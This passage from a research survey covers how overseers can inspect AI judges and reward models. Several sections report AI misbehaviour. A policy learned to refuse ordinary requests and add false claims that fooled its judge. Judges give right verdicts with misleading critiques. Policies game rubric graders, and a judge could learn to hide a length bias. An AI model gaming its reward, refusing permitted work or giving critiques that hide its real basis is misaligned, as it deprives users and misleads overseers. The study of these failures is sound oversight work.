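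Nadaf also steered Skywork's model along directions for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging. The score rose linearly with the strength of the steering, and each slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between that concept's direction and w. The formula for the score would produce this pattern by itself if Nadaf added the directions just before the head, so the test may add little causal evidence beyond the cosines.

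### Using sparse features to find influential data

Layers are too large to correspond to reasons, so some researchers analyse sparse features instead, as in SARM. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used them to find the preference data that taught a reward model about safety. They trained scalar reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations three-quarters of the way through its layers. They gave each feature a score,

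s = (activity in preferred answers − activity in rejected answers) / (sum of the two + C)

where C is the average of that sum over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with a total activity of 300 in preferred answers and 100 in rejected ones, with C at 100, scores 200/500, or 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the most extreme scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They then ranked the preference pairs by how strongly these features favoured the preferred answer.

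To test the ranking, they reversed the labels on the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows RewardBench results for the 3-billion-parameter model with 5% of the labels reversed.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the gap in reward | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

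Reversing the pairs chosen by safety features damaged safety judgments but not chat judgments. The features therefore identify data that matters specifically for safety, which is equally useful to an overseer and to someone who wants to sabotage a reward model.

The evidence that the method finds mislabelled data is weaker. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the safety score from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger model and from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller one. But reversing 0.5% of labels at random also raised the smaller model's score, to 93.2, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues infer from the better scores that the removed pairs were noisy. A more direct test would be to plant known errors in the data, train the reward model and autoencoder on it, and count how many errors the ranking finds.

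These experiments test what new models learn from the data. They don't switch off a feature in the original reward model to see whether its scores change, so they can't show that the original model relied on the 32 features. The steering test on SARM did change scores, but SARM is designed to compute its score as a weighted sum of its features.

The labels may also mislead. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, has a label about engaging in or promoting harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Its score is +0.59, so it is more active in the preferred, supposedly safer, answers, whereas an overseer who had only the label would expect a negative score. The feature may respond to answers that name a harm in order to refuse a request.

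### Probes on 50 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether judges that give wrong verdicts still hold the information needed for right ones. They used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judges, averaged over both orders of the answers, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the same judges' activations and tested on held-out pairs matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

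Much of that gain could come from length. Always choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9% accuracy on this set, and the probe could learn this rule from the human labels, which the judges never saw. The researchers therefore removed the linear influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

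The activations therefore contain some information about which answer is better that the nine features don't capture. The network may represent many facts about the two answers without ever combining them into an overall comparison, and the probe can learn from the labels how to combine them. So the result doesn't show that the judge had identified the right answer internally and then output the wrong one.

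The results on other benchmarks support this caution. A probe trained on LLMBar scored 29 points lower on RewardBench 2 than the judges' own verdicts did. A probe that detected a general judgment of quality should have transferred better. Even a probe trained on several benchmarks together gained only about 3 points on a new one.

The size of the gain also depends on how well length alone predicts the labels.

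| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe is nearly useless on JudgeBench, where length is also nearly useless. An overseer can measure the first column with a small labelled sample before deciding whether to train a probe.

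Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that probes would also give no advantage when a judge grades one answer at a time against a rubric, because the judge has no second answer to favour for its length or position. They tested this on two sets of human-graded answers in Indian languages, and the probes did no better than the judges' own scores. This is weak support for their explanation, because the judges may have been unable to do the task at all. Each set had only 80 human scores, and the correlations with those scores were close to zero for both the judges (−0.006 and +0.013) and the probes (+0.017 and −0.053). The paper also cites earlier work in which combining information from several layers did improve scores for single answers.

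### Interventions on 41 judges

The same study intervened on 41 of the judges to find where a verdict forms. The researchers replaced the internal state at the verdict position with the state from a run in which the two answers had swapped places. The replacement typically began to reverse the verdict 58% of the way through the layers. When they instead used the model's own output layer to translate each intermediate state into a verdict, the result first matched the final verdict at 91%. An overseer who relies on this readout therefore sees the verdict well after the point where replacing the state begins to reverse it. These depths are rough because the researchers tried only ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

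They also located biases. An attention part consists of many parallel units called heads. Removing the heads most involved in position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced it by 51% on others. Removing a direction associated with length changed a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection.

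These removals come closer than any of the probe results to showing that the judges use a component, because removing it weakened a dependence already present in their verdicts. But removing the length direction didn't improve agreement with the human labels, as it should have if each judge had already computed a correct verdict that length bias was overriding. A further test would be to remove the direction that the preference probe reads and see whether the verdicts get worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges use what the probes detect.

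None of this evidence compares activations with critiques. The researchers took each verdict from the probabilities the network assigned to the possible verdicts, and they counted one pass through the network per verdict. The judges therefore seem to have written no critique before giving a verdict, although the paper doesn't say so outright. Several of these judges, such as the DeepSeek-R1 models, normally reason at length before answering and may behave differently when they do.

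### Judges that write before deciding

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tests whether a judge's activations just before its verdict can predict whether it would choose the other answer if the two were swapped. The four judges wrote brief reasoning, then a confidence score and a verdict. The researchers trained a probe on 534 JudgeBench pairs, using activations from the original answer order only, then applied it unchanged to MT-Bench.

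They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen unstable pair a higher risk than a randomly chosen stable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The baseline combines the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the probabilities behind that choice, and the lengths of the answers.

| Judge | Unstable pairs | Baseline | Probe | Probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
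| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts for any judge, so the instability came from the order and not from chance. An overseer with a limited budget could use such a probe to choose which pairs to judge twice.

The judge's activations evidently contain warning signs that its stated confidence leaves out. Shaik and colleagues didn't test whether the judge's written critique contains them too. The natural comparison would be a classifier trained on the critique, and without it the study can't show that the critique leaves them out. They also describe their results as only predictive, so the judge may not use the information the probe detects.

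*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests five general models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, rather than judges, on yes-or-no questions. A probe on the activations just before the reasoning began predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The probe did worse on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where writing out the reasoning raised the accuracy of four of the five models by 3 to 24 points.

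The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction as the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than random pushes of the same size. In one case the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. An overseer could catch the Messi case by checking whether the premises are true, and the others by checking whether the conclusion follows. Neither check would catch a steered answer for which the model could find true and sufficient reasons.

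The same paper's results suggest that replacing a critique with its opposite is a harder test to interpret than it seems. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on questions about anachronisms, which the models could mostly answer without reasoning, substituting faulty reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. If judges behave the same way, a changed verdict after the swap would show that a critique can sway the judge, but not that the original critique had any effect.

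### Judging in vectors

LatentGRM, the judge in *Judging in Latent Space*, writes no critique. At each step it passes forward a weighted blend of the embeddings of its ten most likely tokens, whereas an ordinary judge picks one token. It learns from written evaluations that a second network has compressed into vectors, at about eight tokens per vector. On four benchmarks, LatentGRM used 64 to 79 vectors and ran about six to seven times faster than a matched text judge, which wrote 582 to 721 tokens. With five votes per comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.0% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for the text judge.

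Overseers can't read the vectors, so the developers trained an interpreter to turn them back into text. In 94.0% of the evaluations tested, the interpreter recovered every grade (met, partly met or not met), compared with 18.6% for a version given the prompt but no vectors.

However, the vectors in that test came from compressing a written evaluation, so the interpreter only had to recover that text. When LatentGRM judges on its own, there is no written original to check the interpreter's text against. The interpreter also receives the prompt, the rubric and both answers, so it could write a plausible evaluation partly from those. In one test on the judge's own vectors, another model used the interpreter's text to revise 240 answers. Of these revisions, 57.5% met every criterion, compared with 56.7% using a text judge's critique and 34.2% with no feedback. The interpreter's text is therefore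 useful for revising answers, but it may not describe what decided the verdict.

The earlier test, in which the researchers change one criterion, doesn't depend on the interpreter. For a question about who created Superman, the original rubric asked for a concise answer, and the changed version asked for thorough, enriching details. If the judge follows its rubric, this change should move it towards the longer answer. Across 398 pairs, such changes moved the log-odds of the favoured answer by 4.58 on average, enough to raise a judge's probability of choosing an answer from 50% to 99%. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect.

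Part of the shift comes directly from the changed rubric in the prompt. When the original rubric was restored and only the vectors were replayed, the shift was 2.75, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 94%. The vectors therefore carry the effect of the criterion to the verdict. This is better causal evidence than exists for most text judges, but it covers only the criterion that changed. A judge could respond correctly to every such edit and still favor longer responses.

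The paper also includes a judge trained to go directly from the rubric and answers to a verdict. Over four benchmarks with five votes, it averaged 71.8%, compared with 72.1% for the text judge and 73.5% for LatentGRM. A network can evidently learn to reach most of these verdicts without writing anything, which makes it more plausible that some written critiques have no effect on the verdict. This isn't proof, because the text judge is a separate model and may depend on its critique.

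### A fixed target or a set of words

Scalar reward models are easier to analyze this way because the vector w stays the same for every prompt and every intervention ends in one number. With a generative judge, a change early in the critique alters all the text after it, so the researcher has to separate the direct effect on the verdict from the effect of the new words. But the critique also suggests which reasons to test, which a scalar head does not. An overseer who reads that an answer won for its accuracy can test that reason by looking for accuracy in the activations or by editing the answer.

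Critiques can leave out information that is present in the activations, and so can a single score. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a middle layer of scalar reward models predicted human labels better than the final score did, with the rank correlation rising by 0.2 to 0.3. The lack of words that could mislead therefore doesn't make a score more faithful to the activations than a critique.

The access an overseer needs depends on the method:

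| Access | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|
| Scores or verdicts only | Edit answers and swap cues, but use none of the methods in this section |
| Activations from each run | Train probes, given labelled examples |
| Activations and the weights of a scalar head | Split the score by layer |
| Permission to change activations during a run | Steer, ablate and patch |
| The preference data and the means to retrain | Repeat the tests in *SAFER* |

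An overseer who downloads an open-weight model has everything the tests require except the preference data, which the developer may not have released. For a closed model, the developer has to run the tests or give the overseer a controlled way to run them. The developer can provide this access without handing over the weights, because an interface that returns activations is enough for a probe, and one that also lets the overseer change them is enough for patching. The overseer also needs assurance that the interface runs the same version of the reward model that trains the policy, since retraining can change what a direction or a feature represents.

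## What training does to reasons and scores

RRM-32B and RM-R1, both trained mainly to get the verdict right, often picked the right answer but missed the reference reason. Outcome-only training gives the same reward to every critique that ends in the right verdict. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts can then pick up any bad preference that the critiques failed to reveal.

### Why a right verdict leaves the critique free

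*Judging the Justification* gives a short formal statement of the problem. A judge reads a comparison and writes a critique and a verdict. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then

expected reward = average over comparisons of P(right verdict)

P(right verdict) is the total probability of all the critiques that end in the right verdict, so it doesn't depend on which critiques they are. Two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one always finds the real fault and the other always praises the layout.

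Reinforcement learning usually samples several judgments of the same pair of responses and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. Suppose six of eight judgments reach the right verdict, but two of those six do so for bad reasons. All six receive the same reward, so training reinforces the bad reasons as strongly as the sound ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this matters more for judges than for models that solve mathematical problems. A mathematical problem usually has many possible answers, so bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one, but a judge has only two possible verdicts. A judge that finds the decisive fault in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 70% of the time, and 30 of every 70 right verdicts (43%) will lack a sound reason. With 1,000 possible answers, guessing would add only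 0.06 percentage points to its accuracy. Developers often remove true-or-false questions from mathematical training data for this reason, but they can't do the same with comparisons of two answers.

On HelpSteer3, the researchers found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Correct verdicts with flawed critiques were very rare on mathematical problems. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from a human one, and people can reasonably disagree more about critiques than about algebra.

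A shortcut such as picking the longer answer can be harder to unlearn than guessing. If the shortcut is right well over half the time, training will keep reinforcing it.

None of this proves that outcome-only training makes critiques worse. When a judge needs its critique to work out the verdict, as in a long calculation, rewarding correct verdicts also rewards useful critiques.

### Critiques after outcome-only training

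Lai and colleagues trained each of two Qwen3 judges in two ways on the same comparisons. One version earned a reward for every right verdict. The other, R-Align, earned it only if the verdict was right and a grading model found that the critique matched a reference explanation. The table shows spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose critiques don't match the reference explanation.

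| Judge | Benchmark | Before training | Outcome-only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

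Outcome-only training made the larger judge's reasons worse on all three benchmarks, even as its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. The smaller judge hardly changed. Lai and colleagues conclude that outcome-only training encourages superficial shortcuts, but only the larger judge's results clearly support this.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar decline in rationale consistency, the share of experts' points that a judge recovers. Outcome-only training lowered it from 25% to 21% on HelpSteer3 and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. They also had DeepSeek-R1 label the faults in each stated reason. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and more reasons were too vague to check. An overseer can check whether a required paragraph is missing, but can do little to check a reason like "B is more detailed".

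The researchers argue that the judge stops checking evidence because checking takes effort and barely raises the reward. The reward for correct verdicts followed almost the same curve whether or not they also rewarded reasons, so a developer who monitored only that curve would not have noticed the decline.

### Judges trained on their reasons

Several groups now reward the critique as well as the verdict. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with few human critiques. The table compares their method with four others, including RationaleRM (Wang, Liu and colleagues) and RM-NLHF (Wang, Wang and colleagues).

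| Method | Standard for the critique | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| R-Align | Explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro, partly from experts' comments | No reward unless the critique passes |
| RationaleRM | Experts' separate points | Multiplies the reward for the verdict |
| RM-NLHF | Main points of human critiques, or a second model's estimate of the match | Bonus for right verdicts |
| DeCert | Checks on the critique's claims, without a reference explanation | Ranks sampled judgments |
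| EnGRICH | Key points that a model learned to write from human critiques | Bonus for right verdicts |

RationaleRM gives a judge more credit when the reasons that match the experts' come early in its list. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29. Multiplying this score by the reward for the verdict raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25% to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The judges were also 6 to 9 points more accurate on JudgeBench than outcome-only versions.

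When the researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. A judge can evidently learn to write better reasons without learning to base its verdict on them.

EnGRICH uses 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. From the first group, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. The score is

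critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e count the matched, missing and incorrect points. With three matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. If the incorrect point were missing instead, it would be 6/8, or 0.75, so an error costs more than an omission. For a 12-billion-parameter judge, removing this score from training raised the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%.

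DeCert, the system in *Judging the Justification*, checks whether a critique's claims are true, cover the important issues and support the verdict. Its developers sample eight judgments per comparison and rank those with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. They then rank judgments with the same verdict by the quality of their critiques. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs contrast two judgments that both reached the right verdict, which outcome-only training wouldn't distinguish. Adding these pairs raised a score for agreement with experts' points from 0.22 to 0.26. DeCert doesn't train on experts' points, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the measures it trains on.

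### Faithful critiques or a better match to the grader

All five methods grade the text and the verdict, and none checks what produced the verdict. A judge that always picks the longer answer and writes an expert-sounding critique can earn full reward whenever the longer answer is better. An honest critique that gave length as the reason, like the one in the flour example, would score badly. Training could therefore teach the judge to stop relying on length, or merely to stop mentioning it, in which case the overseer would lose the clue that exposed the problem.

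Some of the improvement seems to come from matching the grader better. RationaleRM gained 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of its training data, but only 1.4 on creative writing labeled by different annotators. The experts' lists contain only faults, so the judge may have dropped praise partly because praise never earned credit. In R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing.

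A judge can also exploit the model that grades its critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that rewarding a judge only for the share of points it recovers from human critiques tends to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises without the intended improvement. They also trained a model to estimate critique quality for cases without a human critique. When they left this model fixed, it became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, so they had to keep updating it.

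DeCert provides the best evidence of a deeper change. In its tests with edited answers, the trained Llama 3.1 8B judge updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%, and repeated outdated claims 11.1% of the time, down from 34.0%. Training also reduced at least one irrelevant influence on the judge's verdicts, the order of the answers. The judge kept its verdict after a swap in 74.2% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, up from 61.2%.

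A more direct test of faithfulness would repeat the author-label, date and reversed-critique experiments both before and after training. None of the five groups seems to have reported such a test.

### From a judge's reasons to a policy

Lai and colleagues trained two copies of the same policy, one with RRM-32B as the judge and the other with Qwen3-14B. Each copy earned a reward when its judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer, with a penalty for excessive length. The two judges' accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily under both. But the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the copy trained with RRM-32B, the judge with more spurious correctness, got worse.

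The paper then compared seven judges. The quality of the resulting policy correlated at 0.95 with how often a judge got both the verdict and the reason right on HelpSteer3, but at only 0.37 with accuracy alone. The sample is small, and six of the judges are versions of Qwen3 in two sizes. The low correlation for accuracy also depends on RRM-32B. Without that judge, the paper's printed scores give correlations of about 0.90 for verdict and reason together and 0.81 for accuracy, which are too close to tell apart with six judges.

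Training the same judge with and without a reward for reasons gives better evidence that the reasons matter. The table gives policies' scores before training and after training with each kind of judge.

| Study | Test of the policy | Before | Outcome-only judge | Judge also trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
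| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Creative writing | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Instruction following | 84.8 | 83.7 | 87.1 |

In a direct comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the policy trained with their judge beat the policy trained with an outcome-only judge 52% of the time, lost 39% of the time, and tied the rest.

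The results all agree, but each comes from a team testing its own method. When Li, Wang and colleagues ran the earlier methods, they found almost no benefit. On creative writing, policies trained with their versions of RationaleRM and RM-NLHF scored 18.9 and 19.7, compared with 19.2 for the outcome-only judge. Language models also scored many of these tests, and a policy can learn to exploit those models too.

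### Score-only, reasoning and rubric judges compared

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train policies against several kinds of judge. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the reference judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. One kind of Qwen3 judge output a score immediately. A second kind learned from the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. A third kind received a rubric from the reference judge but scored without reasoning.

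The score-only judges were language models that predicted a score as text, so the experiment did not test scalar-head reward models. Agreement in the table is a standard coefficient multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | The policy's reference score as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14B | 87.8 | Fell |
| Score only with a rubric, 14B | 89.7 | Followed a similar pattern |
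| Reasoning, learned from the reference judge, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, trained only on right scores, 8B | 86.0 | Followed a similar pattern to score-only |

Every policy earned high scores from the judge that trained it. The rubric improved the judge's agreement but didn't prevent over-optimization. The reasoning judge that had learned from the reference judge's reasoning was clearly the best, as measured by the reference judge's scores.

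The researchers then read the answers and found that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and to add false claims that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. The reference judge continued to accept these answers even after the researchers added instructions against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

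The reasoning judge probably shared weaknesses with the reference judge whose reasoning it had copied, so a policy that learned to get undeserved high scores from one could also get them from the other. The reference score fell as the policy exploited the score-only judges, but it rose with the reasoning judge, so the failure didn't show up in the score.

### Rubric scores that rise as answers get worse

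Rubric-based training can fail because the judge grades the criteria wrongly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, not used in training, graded the same answers against the same criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The two scores stayed close when gpt-oss-120b was the judge.

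The judges' wrong passes fell into three groups of similar size. Some answers met only part of a criterion, some never stated what the judge inferred from them, and some were merely on the right topic. The wrong grade in the sodium bicarbonate example was an error of this kind. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as gpt-oss-120b, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

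*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that gave answers high scores for claiming to be correct. At one stage of training, all eight sampled answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score couldn't distinguish them.

Accurate grading doesn't help when the rubric omits something important. After training with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, the same panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% was for checking truth or avoiding unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this imbalance a plausible cause but did not test it by changing the rubrics.

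The formula that combines the grades can also cause the failure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. The same model graded the answers on both sets of criteria. The trained policy's answers were four times as long, but shortening them by 42% did not restore the lost quality.

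Changing how the reward combined the criteria recovered part of the loss. Training with the same wording, but giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered a third. Having the judge rate the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, but removed the separate grades an overseer could inspect.

The damage varied by subject. Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy in medicine but strongly preferred the trained one in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained policy 1% of the time and another preferred it 90% of the time, so it is unclear whether training made the science answers worse.

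### Whether a reader could have seen the problem earlier

In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training score peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked halfway through. Someone watching only the training score would have had no warning that the panel's score had started to fall.

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The researchers checked newly passed criteria every 25 steps. At the first check, all three panel models rejected 39% of them, and this share later rose to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. An overseer who compared a sample of new passes with the answers could have caught the errors well before step 200, while one who read only the grades would have seen the policy meeting more and more criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026)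 uses a similar check, in which a stronger judge regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps.

Rubrics also allow a check without a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. The measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run.

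Sorting the criteria by type might reveal that one is missing, which checking grades can't do. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that ask for something to be present, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, among the others. An overseer who saw this split would have had a reason to check the answers for errors and padding.

Some warnings were available before training began. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested edits to the untrained policy's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. The test needs only scores, so an overseer can also run it on a scalar-head reward model, but a written list of criteria makes it easier to decide which edits to try.

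The evidence for critiques is weaker. RRM-32B's poor reasons were measurable before anyone trained a policy with it, but Lai and colleagues linked them to the policy's decline only afterwards, and they needed reference explanations to do so. In a related experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a policy's answers included requirements the user had never made. One of GPT-4.1's critiques attributed these requirements to the user, an error an overseer could have spotted by comparing the critique with the prompt. The researchers did not test whether critiques gave an earlier warning than scores. They discovered this persuasion by reading the policy's answers, which an overseer can do with any reward model.

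## Studies of human auditors and reports from developers

Written reasons help an overseer only if they reveal faults the overseer would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested this since 2022, mostly by asking people to find errors in a model's answer with and without a critique. Fewer studies test the slightly different task of auditing a judge, which is to notice that a verdict is wrong or rests on a bad reason.

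### Critiques that point people to flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticize summaries. Paid labelers read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. In half the trials they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

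Labelers found something to criticize in the model's summaries 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with critiques. To test whether they were catching more faults or just accepting more complaints, the researchers had people write summaries containing a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who had written these summaries judged about the same share of the labelers' criticisms valid in both conditions (73% and 71%), so the extra criticisms were no worse than the rest.

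Even with critiques to help them, labelers missed the planted flaw more than half the time. They were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the critiques may have helped partly by pointing them to passages they would have skipped. That would still benefit an overseer who can't read everything.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried a harder task with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

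CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews did contain fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly filtered its critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding new ones.

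Longer critiques catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues control the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticizes two passages, and another scores 1.4 and criticizes four. With a bonus of 0.2 per passage, the totals are 2.4 and 2.2, and the first critique wins. With a bonus of 0.5, they are 3.0 and 3.4, and the second wins. The researchers don't know which setting would most help the people who label training data. The overseer sees only the faults that remain after a second reward model makes this selection.

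CriticGPT also found problems in training answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of that gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. These answers also had no planted faults, so the figures don't measure how often a critique persuaded a contractor of a fault that wasn't there.

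Another layer of criticism may help a little. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged critiques of a model's answers to Chinese university-entrance mathematics questions, and then critiques of those critiques. Their accuracy was 53.1% at the first level and 56.3% at the second, compared with 46.1% for the model's original answers.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

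A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. One method picks the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
3. Another method has the model criticize both answers. A person checks whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the method picks the answer with the less serious fault.
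4. The researchers compare the quality of the answers that the two methods pick.

If choosing answers by the model's own rating gives better answers than choosing by its critiques, the model is detecting flaws that the critiques leave out. This happened on summaries and a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. All the models date from 2022 and were trained without reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current judges.

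The gap can appear even when the model isn't leaving out a good reason for its judgment. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize the writing style of a labeler who often makes mistakes, and mark the answer down without finding a mistake in it. An overseer would want to know about that shortcut, but no critique of the answer's content would reveal it. The gap resembles the one detected with probes between a judge's activations and its verdicts.

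When a reward model outputs both a critique and a separate score, as CLoud does, an overseer could first read the cases where the critique is favourable but the score is low. In those cases, one of the two reflects something the other leaves out. Nobody seems to have tested whether this finds more faults than reading randomly chosen critiques.

### Explanations that arrive with a verdict

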